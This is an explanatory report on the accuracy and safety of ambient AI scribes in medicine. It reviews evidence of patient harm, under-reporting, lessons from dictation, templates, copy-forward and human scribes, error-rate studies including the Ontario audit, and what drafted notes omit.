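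Neither Healthwatch nor The Next Web describes a physical injury in any of the four cases. The woman with the false diagnosis called the experience "very traumatising", which is itself a harm. She caught the error before anyone treated her for it, but a patient without medical training might have missed it. The missing migraine instruction could leave someone without medicine, and a GP who trusted the letter with the wrong drug name could prescribe the wrong drug.

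*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports on a patient who agreed to AI transcription and then found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter. The American insurance case shows how a false entry like this can harm a patient. Fortune (2025) reports another NHS case, in which an AI tool that was not an ambient scribe produced false diagnoses that the practice apparently failed to correct before they entered the patient's record.

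The largest collection of complaints comes from the University of California, San Francisco. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed written comments that doctors sent through the scribe's app. Doctors commented on 467 (0.93%) of 50,123 real consultations between June 2024 and October 2025. After the researchers removed comments on matters such as feature requests, 18.5% of the rest were about medicines, including wrong names and doses, and 9.5% were about confusion over who had said something or who was present.

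These comments describe faults that a doctor had noticed, so they are evidence of hazards rather than injuries. Only 55 of the 470 doctors sent any comments, and one of them sent 151. Dai and colleagues warn that doctors who sent none may still have had safety concerns, since many may correct the draft without commenting.

Entries in public incident databases also need careful reading. OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* classifies an audit of AI scribes in Ontario, Canada, as an "incident", a category for harm that has happened. The machine-generated entry identifies no injured patient, but infers from errors in testing and some actual use that harm must have occurred, at least indirectly.

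AI scribes might harm some patients without making an error, by discouraging them from speaking openly. Healthwatch commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026, in which 48% said they would be comfortable with a scribe during a routine health check, but only 28% when discussing mental health and 23% when discussing domestic abuse. If a patient keeps quiet about abuse because software is listening, the consultation is less useful even though the note records it accurately.

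### Why so few reports

In the UK, staff and patients can report problems with medical products to the regulator, the MHRA, through its Yellow Card scheme. The scheme received five reports about AI scribes in the year to the beginning of May, according to HSJ (2026), a magazine for health service managers. The reports concerned incorrect information, failures to save files, and patient consent.

The national scheme's five reports are an implausibly low count of problems. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 45 of the 141 GPs who used a scribe said errors occurred often or always, including 20 who reported errors with significant to critical implications. So the number of doctors with serious concerns in one modest survey was four times the number of reports to the national scheme. Most of those doctors presumably fixed the errors before signing the notes, which prevents harm but also removes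 the reason to report.

The reporting site listed only three of the 23 scribe suppliers registered with NHS England when HSJ checked. People could use a separate form to report problems with the other 20, which the MHRA added to the site after HSJ asked about them.

Many patients would not know there was anything to report. Of the 2,795 people in Healthwatch's poll who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of an AI scribe being used. Often there probably wasn't a scribe, but a patient who does not know about the software will blame the doctor for a strange line in a letter.

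Hospitals often miss even harm that happens on their own wards. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, by the US health department's inspector general, checked whether hospitals had recorded cases of harm that the office had already identified among Medicare patients. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% of 266 events were missing from the hospitals' systems, and that in 46% of those cases staff had not considered the event to be harm. A scribe error that misleads a different doctor eight months later would be much harder to recognise.

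Lawsuits will take longer to reveal a problem. Brady (2026) warns in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that scribe errors could lead to lawsuits, but cases often reach court many years after the care in question. CRICO's figures stop in 2023, before most clinicians who now use a scribe had started using one.

So a small number of reports could mean very little harm or a good deal of it. Following patients directly would give a better answer, but it would take a very large study. If reviewers followed up 1,000 signed notes and found no injuries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by the usual 95% standard. That would be up to 3,000 injuries a year in a health service with a million such consultations annually.

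Safety bodies have begun to look for cases more actively. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, has opened a reporting route for AI incidents, and one of its vice presidents says in HIT Consultant that the effects of AI on health care are not yet clear. In England, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) announced an investigation of AI scribes on 6 August 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026). HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says existing routes for reporting AI incidents are too immature to give confidence that anyone is spotting new risks. The investigators will examine how scribes have contributed or might contribute to harm, and who is accountable for their safety. They will focus on adult acute hospital care rather than GP surgeries, and expect to publish in summer 2027.

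## What went wrong with earlier documentation tools, and what does that predict for AI scribes?

Direct evidence of harm from AI scribes is scarce, but earlier tools give some idea of where they might make errors. Doctors already used dictation software, templates, copy-and-paste and human assistants to help write notes, and researchers have studied the mistakes that came with each. An AI scribe does some of the work of all four, so it could share some of their faults.

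### Dictation software

Speech recognition software picks the most likely wording, so it can replace an unfamiliar word with a familiar one that sounds similar. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) studied 217 notes dictated by 144 doctors in two US health systems. The software produced a first version of each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers replayed each recording at different speeds to make their own transcript, then compared all three versions with it. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change the note's meaning and so affect the patient's care, billing or a lawsuit.

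| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software output | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

In one note, documentation software replaced Rapamune, which prevents the rejection of transplanted organs, with verapamil, a heart and blood pressure drug, and kept the dose at 4 mg a day. In another, it changed a patient's age from 17 to 70. In a third, it added the word "no" and so recorded a blocked bile duct as clear.

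The doctors who signed the notes were responsible for only part of the fall from 63.6% to 7.8%. Transcriptionists first removed about nine in ten of the clinically significant errors, and the doctors' review then halved the number that remained. With an AI scribe there is normally no transcriptionist, so that halving is a better guide than the whole fall to what sign-off can do, though only a rough one. The transcriptionists had presumably removed the easiest errors, so doctors might catch a larger share of the errors in a raw draft, but they would also have far more to find.

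Some of the errors that everyone missed were serious. In one signed note, a prescription for the opioid oxycodone was missing the instruction to take it only as needed. Transcriptionists marked inaudible words with question marks and a blank for the doctor to fill in, but 16 signed notes (7.4%) still contained these marks. Three of the missing words were clinically significant. The doctors probably had not read those notes closely.

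Many doctors now dictate straight into the record and correct the text themselves. Zhou and colleagues cite an Australian study of emergency department clinicians in which dictated records contained 4.3 times as many errors as typed ones and took 18% longer to produce.

These error rates don't carry over directly to AI scribes, which condense what they transcribe. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (2025) tested five products on simulated visits. The four that produced transcripts averaged 13.9 transcript errors per visit, but on average only 19.5% of those errors reached the note.

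However, a note has to keep drug names. In a consultation, a patient may also mumble or mispronounce a name that a dictating doctor would say clearly. A language model might correct some of these errors from context, since 4 mg would be a strange dose of verapamil. The context would give much less evidence of an error when both the drug and the dose are plausible.

### Templates and default text

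A template supplies headings and often normal findings, which the doctor is supposed to change or delete when they don't apply. Leaving a default in place takes no effort, and the line looks the same as one the doctor typed after examining the patient. In a study by Berdahl and colleagues, observers watched doctors examine patients and could confirm only about half of what the doctors documented.

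Yadav, Kazanji and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Accuracy of Physical Examination Findings in Initial Progress Notes*, tested the accuracy of notes without observing the examinations. They reviewed 500 notes from a Michigan hospital that moved from paper to electronic records in 2012. According to Fierce Healthcare, they chose patients with one of five conditions whose physical signs do not change, such as an amputated leg or a permanently irregular heartbeat. A note that describes normal pulses in both feet of a patient who has one leg must therefore be wrong.

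Doctors using the new software recorded inaccurate findings more often than doctors writing by hand (24.4% versus 4.4%), but they left out the abnormality less often (17.6% versus 41.2%). Experience did not seem to protect against inaccuracies, since senior doctors had a higher rate (17.3%) than residents (5.3%).

The hospital's doctors were still new to the software, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of templates from those of copied text or other features of electronic records. But one would expect default text to produce this pattern of more false findings and fewer omissions.

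Prompts can also make notes more complete in useful ways. *Strategies for improving physician documentation in the emergency department* (Lorenzetti, Quan and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 19 studies of attempts to improve notes. In a British study, a pre-printed form for children's admissions raised the average number of core details recorded from 17.6 to 24 out of 25. At a Canadian children's hospital, staff stamped charts with a reminder to document home life, education, alcohol, drugs, smoking and sex. The share of charts with a newly documented psychosocial problem rose from 10% to 16%. Most of the 19 studies checked whether an item appeared in the chart, not whether it was true.

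Notes tend to include something under each heading, and topics without a heading are easier to leave out. The SOAP layout has a place for the examination but no specific place for a patient's money worries. An AI scribe using that layout could invent a throat examination and leave out the money worries.

### Copy-forward

Electronic records also let clinicians paste an earlier note into a new one and update it, which saves retyping facts that have not changed. Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes*, studied hospital notes at the University of California, San Francisco. Across 23,630 notes, according to the American Medical Association's *Copy, paste, repeat*, the writers had typed 18% of the text, copied 46% from other notes and imported 36% from sources such as test results.

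*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analysed 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system. It counted text as duplicate if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. By that measure, 50.1% of all text was duplicate, and the share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020.

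Steinkamp and his co-authors see copying as a reasonable response to software that requires a new document for every encounter. They also warn that an error can spread through so many copies that nobody can correct it. They measured duplication and not errors, so they did not test this warning, but real cases fit it. AHRQ PSNet's *“Copy and Paste” Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* describes a man whose record contained his wife's gynaecological history. A doctor had probably entered it in the wrong chart and then pulled it into later notes.

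Grattan and colleagues had a reviewer compare the copied text in 173 intensive care notes with orders, drug charts and scan reports. The reviewer found 521 errors, about three per note. One note still included a plan to stop a heart drug that the team had already restarted. Outdated statements like this, the errors one would most expect from copying, made up only 11% of the total, while omissions made up 61%. The reviewer could not see the rest of each note, so some of the "omitted" facts may have been in text the doctor typed. Only the outdated statements became more common as the share of copied text rose, which suggests that copying was not the main cause of the other errors.

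The best-known evidence that copying notes leads to wrong diagnoses is weaker than its reputation suggests. *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (Singh, Giardina and colleagues, 2013) examined 190 diagnostic errors from two US health systems. Doctors had pasted earlier notes into the visit note in 7.4% of the cases, or about 14. Copying mistakes contributed to the error in 35.7% of those, or about five. That is under 3% of all 190 errors, though an essay on AHRQ PSNet gives the figure as more than 35%. Problems with taking the history, examining the patient and ordering tests were far more common.

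Singh and colleagues may have underestimated the effect. The visits took place in 2006 and 2007, well before copying reached the levels that Steinkamp and colleagues found. The reviewers also had only the records, so they could have mistaken a false statement in a copied note for a true one.

AI scribes might reduce copying, because they draft a new note from each conversation. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026) found less copied-forward text in AI-assisted emergency notes, though it did not assess their accuracy. But once a clinician has signed a false statement, the next clinician can still copy it. If the scribe draws on the patient's record, it may also repeat the error in a new note without anyone copying it.

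### Human scribes

A human scribe follows the consultation and types the note for the doctor to sign. Human scribes are the closest of the four earlier tools to an AI scribe, because they also have to choose which parts of a conversation belong in the record.

Pranaat, Mohan and colleagues (2017), in *Use of Simulation Based on an Electronic Health Records Environment*, showed five obstetrics and gynaecology scribes films of three simulated visits in their specialty. The scribes wrote their notes in a copy of the record system they used every day. Only 17% of the facts they recorded appeared in all five notes on the same visit, and 26% appeared in just one. For one visit, the longest note was more than three times as long as the shortest.

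In another visit, the history in an expert's model note contained 50 facts, and the scribes recorded between 10 and 34 of them. Two scribes also documented parts of an examination that did not take place in the film. Five scribes are too few to give a reliable error rate, and the model note reflects one expert's opinion of what matters, so some omissions may be differences of judgement. Even so, the scribes were experienced and watched the same film without the pressure of a busy clinic.

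The surgical interns whom Treloar and colleagues filmed on ward rounds also varied widely. The major points they left out included patients' concerns. Interns recorded at least one plan incorrectly for 11% of the patients.

### Six predictions that could fail

Together with the research on clinicians' own notes, these studies support six predictions about AI scribes. Each could turn out to be wrong.

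1. AI scribes will confuse drugs and doses that sound alike. This fails if reviewers check many notes against recordings and find few such errors, or find that most drug errors have nothing to do with sound.
2. Some notes will describe examinations that nobody carried out, usually with normal findings. The telephone calls that Fox and colleagues studied have already shown that this can happen. The prediction fails as a general rule if it turns out to be a quirk of one or two products.
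3. Omissions will fall most heavily on psychosocial matters and on concerns that the patient raised. This fails if AI scribes leave out those points no more often than equally important points that are biomedical or that the clinician raised.
4. Clinicians' review will remove many errors, but not all. This fails if signed notes contain about as many errors as the drafts, or almost none.
5. Errors that survive sign-off will persist in the record. This fails if later clinicians correct most of them instead of repeating them.
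6. Patients who read their notes will find some errors that clinicians missed. This fails if the mistakes they report are nearly all trivial or turn out not to be mistakes.

The prediction that review will catch some errors but not all is the safest, because few checks catch everything or nothing. The share of errors it catches matters more, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest a starting estimate of about half.

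The prediction about omissions is less certain, because interruptions and divided attention may explain some of what people leave out but do not affect software. If AI scribes omit patients' worries anyway, the likely causes are the layout of the note, the supplier's instructions, and the clinical notes the model learned from.

### Where the comparison may break down

A human scribe's bad habit affects a few doctors' notes, but a fault in an AI scribe can affect every clinic that uses it. Togunwa and Platt cite one large practice group whose clinicians produced more than 2.5 million notes with AI scribes in a year. A fault that appeared in one note in a thousand would have affected more than 2,500 of them. Togunwa and Platt suggest that AI errors may be more uniform than human ones and harder to notice, but they did not measure this. Uniform errors could also be easier to correct, because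 a supplier could fix a common fault for everyone at once, while a hospital would have to retrain its doctors one by one.

AI errors may also be less uniform than this suggests. Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, had the model write three notes from each of 14 transcripts of simulated visits. On average, only 53% of the facts were correct in all three versions, and nearly 30% were correct in just one or two. The model was older and general-purpose, and its prompt was a one-line instruction, so these figures are weak evidence about current products. But they do show that a model can have a general weakness, such as leaving things out, without making the same mistake each time. Clinicians who use such a product may know roughly what kind of error to expect without knowing where in the note it will be.

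AI-drafted notes also read more smoothly than raw dictation. Many of the errors that Zhou and colleagues found were obvious nonsense. The dictation software turned "follow up in 3 to 5 days" into "neck veins are evaluated", and the epilepsy drug lamotrigine into "layman will try". A doctor who reads such a line has a good chance of noticing the error. A language model tends to produce grammatical, plausible text even from a faulty transcript, so the same mishearing might reach the doctor as a tidy sentence about neck veins. Some doctors in the study signed notes that still had question marks in them, so errors that look like ordinary prose could be even harder to catch.

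The dictating doctors were also checking their own words. They knew what each sentence was supposed to say, while a doctor with an AI draft has to compare unfamiliar wording with a remembered conversation. Automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output less than it needs, could make errors even easier to miss. Human scribes also write notes for someone else to sign, but Pranaat and colleagues' study cannot show how well doctors catch errors in such notes, because no doctor reviewed the notes in their experiment.

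But unfamiliar wording could also help doctors notice errors. People often overlook mistakes in their own writing because they read what they meant to say. Doctors may also notice more errors in AI drafts because they can often check them while they still remember the consultation well, whereas half of the dictated notes waited about a day or longer for a signature after the transcriptionist had finished.

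## How often do AI scribes make errors, and why do published rates differ so much?

Published error rates for AI scribes range from 1.47% to 97%. Some of this gap comes from real differences between products, but much of it arises because researchers counted different things and judged the notes by different standards.

### The main evaluations

Most evaluations use simulated visits, which let researchers give several products the same conversation and decide in advance what a good note should contain. In an early ChatGPT-4 experiment by Kernberg and colleagues, two experts listed the facts each note should report. The notes averaged 23.6 errors per case, and 86% of the errors were omissions. This result is now mainly of historical interest.

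*Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* reused that experiment's 14 simulated visits and lists of facts to test four commercial scribes and a free one between December 2024 and February 2025. The researchers played each recording from a laptop to a phone about a foot away in a quiet room. On average, the notes omitted or misreported 26.3% of the listed facts, or 16.4 errors per case. The paper's 95% confidence interval for errors per case, 9.0 to 11.0, cannot be right because it does not contain the average. The free product had an error rate of 46.1%, while the commercial ones ranged from 16.7% to 23.3%. All five products reported 35.8% of the facts correctly, and all five failed on 4.3%. On the remaining 59.9%, some products were correct and others were not.

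In a rare comparison on the same material, the chatbot made 23.6 errors per case and the scribes made 16.4. The difference doesn't show how much the underlying models improved, because the chatbot had professional transcripts but almost no instructions, while the scribes had specialised software but had to work from audio.

Biro and colleagues tested two commercial products with scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher played the patient and a medical resident played the doctor. Two residents read each script for each product, which produced 44 draft notes. The residents then checked the drafts and found 127 errors, an average of 2.9 per draft. Of the 44 drafts, 31 (70%) had at least one error. The two products made almost the same number of errors, 66 and 61.

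The lowest percentages come from checking notes sentence by sentence. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors checked 450 notes that a language model had written from transcripts of mock GP consultations. Two doctors reviewed each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The transcripts did not support 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47%). The notes omitted clinically relevant information from 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

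Fox and colleagues describe this work as vendor-affiliated. Its rates are averages over 18 experimental set-ups with different prompts and workflows, so they do not describe any one product. One set-up, in which the model had to extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 unsupported sentences. Elsewhere, rewriting a prompt cut major omissions in 25 notes from 24 to 10. A supplier could therefore change its error rate substantially by changing the model's instructions, without the clinician seeing any difference in the product.

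Only one of the main evaluations used real visits. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. The 31 volunteer physicians judged 356 of their own AI drafts, out of 7,545 that the scribe produced. They reported omissions in 18% of them and invented information in 11.5%. Another 9.3% included something from the visit that should have been left out or attributed to someone else. The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts. They thought 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected.

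The physicians rated the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they could have missed omissions of facts they had forgotten. Most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested, and they may have chosen which ones to rate.

In the most recent of these evaluations, Fox and colleagues tested three commercial products in June and August 2026. They used 142 consultations: 57 recorded UK GP consultations with actors as patients, 45 simulated US clinic visits, and 40 scenarios they wrote themselves. One product generated two versions of each note, so the total was 565 notes.

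Fox and colleagues used AI models to find the errors. A model went through each note 12 times, looking for a particular kind of error on 11 passes and for any other errors on the remaining one. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute these, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes had at least one. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented, the figure was 24.8%.

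Two clinicians checked small samples. A physician on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 findings, and an independent clinician agreed with 12 of 12. The researchers had also mixed in 13 suspected errors that the models had rejected, without telling the clinicians which ones they were, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real. Either the models rejected many real errors, which would make the 31.3% figure too low, or clinicians tend to agree with any error they are shown.

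Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in showing that scribes need evaluating. They did not use the company's products in the study, and they published all 618 findings and every prompt so others can check their work.

### The Ontario audit

The evaluation that made headlines in May 2026 covered 20 products but only two conversations. It appears in the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the audit that the OECD's database classifies as an incident. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, was compiling a list of approved scribes for doctors and other health professionals to buy. It sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The auditors later reviewed the assessors' comments on the 20 approved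 products.

All 20 products made at least one error. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy or the finding "no masses found". Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of their two notes, and six of those missed them in both. The auditors' chart shows only the six, while their text gives both figures, so journalists can report the same failure as affecting 30% or 85% of products.

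These figures are shares of products, and each product wrote only two notes. The 12 products that recorded a wrong drug may have done so in as few as 12 of the 40 notes. Every product also worked from the same recordings, so if one contained a drug name that was hard to make out, most of the 12 might have gotten that same word wrong. The test shows that these errors were widespread across products but gives little information about how often any one product made them.

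The audit is stronger evidence about procurement. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points available to bidders (4%), while a business presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). The approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Bidders needed 371 points overall but had no minimum for accuracy, so a product could score zero on accuracy and still be approved.

Bidders also produced the notes offline, without Supply Ontario watching. They had to declare that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. If any did, their products' ordinary performance was worse than the test suggests. Supply Ontario also asked bidders to describe their safeguards against bias, such as more frequent mistakes with some accents, but not to supply test results. Doctors who use scribes argued in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run,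 Supply Ontario has lessons* that this reliance on suppliers' unverified claims was the audit's most significant finding, ahead of the hallucinations that made headlines.

Supply Ontario rejected the auditors' recommendation to give accuracy, bias and security more weight. It agreed to set minimum scores in future, to consider live demonstrations, and to explore whether scribes could require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note.

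According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, the minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, pointed out that the errors occurred in testing, not in appointments. But the province later approved these products for use in appointments, and the purpose of a test is to predict how they will perform there.

A stronger objection is that the products have changed. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), consultant Will Falk says that the audit describes scribes from 2024 and that newer generations are better. But according to C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a meeting at which the Auditor General spoke, the findings apply to tools available through summer 2025. The approved list took effect in April 2025, so the test must have taken place before then.

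On either date, the Ontario figures are too old to measure current products. Fox and colleagues still found wrong drugs and invented content in products they tested in mid-2026, but it is unclear how much less common such errors have become. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) note more generally in *AI Scribes* that without standardised measurement, researchers cannot compare systems or track changes over time. Running Ontario's two recordings through the current versions of the same 20 products would be an inexpensive first step towards measuring the change.

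### Errors per what?

A hypothetical example shows how much an error rate depends on its denominator. An AI scribe drafts one note from each of ten recorded consultations. Each transcript has 110 sentences and each note has 30, close to the averages in Asgari and colleagues' data. A reviewer finds 4 invented sentences and 38 omissions, with at least one error in nine of the ten notes.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
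|---|---|---|
| Note sentences that are invented | 4 of 300 | 1.3% |
| Transcript sentences wrongly left out | 38 of 1,100 | 3.5% |
| Errors per note | 42 in 10 notes | 4.2 |
| Notes with at least one error | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Products with at least one error | 1 of 1 | 100% |

For the same ten notes, the supplier could accurately advertise an error rate of 1.3% and a critic could accurately cite a rate of 90%.

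Rates per sentence also depend on how much the software writes. If the scribe had written another 300 accurate sentences, the share of invented sentences would have halved, even with the same four inventions. The omission rate looks small because its denominator includes everything said in the consultation, most of which does not belong in a note, such as greetings and repetition. If the reviewer had instead listed 20 key facts for each consultation, and all 38 omissions were among them, the omission rate would be 19%.

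Rates per case can also depend on how many notes researchers draft from each case, which is usually a simulated visit. Suppose the clinic ran its ten recordings through a second product, which also made 42 errors. The rate would still be 4.2 errors per note, but it would be 8.4 per case unless the researchers first averaged the errors in each case's two notes.

Readers can't work out the share of notes with an error from the average number of errors per note, because errors cluster in some notes. In the study by Fox and colleagues, notes averaged 1.1 findings each, but 69% had none and one had 18.

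Converting the published results to errors per note makes them easier to compare.

| Evaluation | Published result | Errors per note | How reviewers looked for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 32% of notes raised a concern | At least 0.4 | Physicians judged drafts of their own visits |
| Fox and colleagues | 31.3% of notes had an error | 1.1, including duplicates | AI models proposed errors and tried to refute them |
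| Biro and colleagues | 70% of notes had an error | 2.9 | Residents reviewed drafts of visits they had acted out |
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% of note sentences, 3.45% of transcript sentences | 4.2 | Doctors checked every sentence |
| *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* | 26.3% of key facts | 16.4 | Graders worked through a list of facts |
| Kernberg and colleagues | 23.6 errors per case | 23.6 | Graders worked through a list of facts |

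The tiny percentages from Asgari and colleagues amount to more errors per note than Biro and colleagues' 70%. But the studies still disagree when their rates use the same denominator, with the average in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* about 40 times Taylor's.

Differences in counting explain some of the remaining gap. Taylor's physicians recorded only whether a draft had each type of error, so three omissions in one note counted once. Fox and colleagues, by contrast, counted some errors more than once, because different passes could find the same error. They estimate that their 618 findings represent between 265 and 529 distinct errors, depending on how one defines a repeat.

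How reviewers looked for errors probably matters more. Graders in the five-product test had a list of roughly 60 facts per visit and marked each one as right or wrong. Taylor's physicians answered the looser question of whether the draft left out anything they would have included. A doctor who writes short notes might not object to a draft that omitted a dozen of those 60 facts.

### Who decides what counts as an error?

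Reviewers can disagree about whether the same sentence is an error. A note might say that a patient "has hay fever" when the patient said only that spring makes them sneeze. One reviewer would accept this as a reasonable inference, and another would call it an invented diagnosis.

Fox and colleagues measured how much such disagreements could matter. They had Claude Opus 5 review all 1,295 suspected errors in 115 of their notes under two different instructions, keeping the notes, transcripts and settings the same. The strict instruction told it to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to, or if it was unsure. The lenient instruction told it to accept a suspected error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. "Lenient" here means quicker to accept that something is an error, which makes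 the scribe look worse.

The model upheld 121 of the suspected errors (9.3%) under the strict instruction and 1,023 (79.0%) under the lenient one. Switching to the lenient instruction added 902 to the upheld errors and removed none. Fox and colleagues also had GPT-5.5's verdicts under the strict instruction, so they could compare the effect of changing the instruction with the effect of changing the reviewer.

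| Reviewer | Instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The instruction had by far the largest effect, but replacing one strict reviewer with another still raised the share of notes with an error from 27.8% to 54.8%. So the headline figure of 31.3% depends partly on which company's model did most of the refuting.

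Reviewers' decisions under the two instructions differed most on matters of documentation practice. When text was accurate but under the wrong heading, the strict reviewers upheld 4.3% of the suspected errors and the lenient one upheld 88.5%. Both answers are sensible, because misplaced text is worth fixing but is arguably not an error.

A strict standard also changes which errors appear most common. In the full study, 32.2% of suspected errors in doses and measurements were upheld on review, because a number either matches the transcript or does not. Only 6.1% of suspected omissions were upheld, because a reviewer can nearly always argue that a missing fact was unimportant. This helps explain why omissions were 23.1% of the errors that Fox and colleagues counted, compared with 54% to 86% in studies with human reviewers.

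The choice of standard can even change how products rank. The worst product's share of upheld errors was 4.5 times the best product's under the strict standard but 1.2 times under the lenient one, and the two worst products swapped places. A hospital choosing between two scribes could therefore choose differently depending on how its reviewers interpreted "error".

Both the reviewers and the software that proposed the errors in this experiment were AI models, so people given the same instructions might have differed by less. The experiment shows that the review standard alone can produce very large differences, but not how much of the gap between the published human audits it explains. Suppliers' own research also suggests that error rates depend on how notes are reviewed. Fox and colleagues cite one supplier that cut its flagged rate from 35.2% to 9.1% on the same notes by treating reasonable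 clinical inferences as supported. Another reported that an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of its notes, while clinicians working without one found errors in 6.2%.

Some evaluations rate notes instead of counting errors. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) tested six products on four standard recordings and scored the notes as poor, good or excellent. All six produced good to excellent notes, but none was consistently free of errors. A buyer who saw only the ratings would learn little about what clinicians would have to correct.

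### What can be said about the true rate

There is no single error rate, because the rate depends on what counts as an error. The best current estimate is that about three in ten drafts contain at least one error that remains after a determined attempt to explain it away. That figure is probably too low for the notes that Fox and colleagues tested, because their models' count left out any errors they did not detect, and the models seem to have rejected some real ones.

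Fox and colleagues found errors in an average of 31.3% of notes, but this figure depends on the mix of consultations they chose and may be too high or too low for a particular clinic. The share of notes with an error was 43.4% for the recorded UK GP consultations, 28.3% for the US visits, and 13.5% for ten scenarios that one of the researchers wrote without deliberately making them difficult for the software.

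Taylor's physicians had concerns about almost the same share of drafts, 32%. The match is partly coincidence, because many of the physicians' concerns were minor, while Fox and colleagues graded 77% of their findings as critical. The share of notes with an omission is more comparable, at 18% in Taylor's evaluation and 15.4% in Fox and colleagues'. Both methods tend to undercount, so their agreement does not prove that either figure is right.

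Nearly every AI draft has an error if we count anything a careful colleague would want to correct. This is less alarming than it sounds, because most notes that people write would probably have one too.

Estimates of serious errors vary as well. Taylor's physicians saw a risk of serious harm in about one in 19 drafts. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, reviewers checked 70 notes and found 13 errors that could lead to severe harm or death. About seven of these were in the 56 notes from the commercial products, or one for every eight notes. Asgari and colleagues used a broader definition, counting any error that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, and found about 0.8 per note.

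Nearly all these figures come from simulated visits, many recorded in good conditions. Real consultations include noise, interruptions and relatives who talk over the patient, so they would probably produce more errors. Every figure also describes drafts that a clinician has not yet corrected. At the rates Fox and colleagues found, 24.8% and 31.3%, a GP who sees 25 patients a day with a similar scribe would get six to eight drafts a day containing an error that even a sceptical reviewer would accept as real.

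## What do AI scribes leave out?

A fact may be missing from an AI-drafted note because nobody said it aloud, the speech recognition software missed it, or the language model left it out when condensing the transcript. These causes need different remedies, since changing the model's instructions can't recover something the microphone never picked up.

### Things nobody says aloud

Rehabilitation shows the limits of audio, because much of a therapist's work is watching how a patient moves. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, took the notes that therapists wrote after 45 hospital sessions and split them into 862 claims. Five language models judged whether the session's transcript supported each claim, and by majority vote 475 of the claims (55%) had no support. Therapists see or measure how well a patient walks, how far,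 and with how much help, and may never say any of this aloud. Draft notes by three language models contained 45% to 64% of the supported claims, but only 8% to 17% of the unsupported ones.

The 55% figure is rough because all five judges agreed on only 381 of the 862 claims. It would probably be lower in general practice, where more of the visit is conversation.

A camera can capture some of what audio misses. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026), ten pharmacists used camera glasses to record simulated interviews about the medicines a patient takes. Google's Gemini model wrote up 100 of these interviews twice, once from video with sound and once from sound alone. It got 98% of 2,160 details right with video, compared with 81% from sound alone, and omissions fell from 358 to 10.

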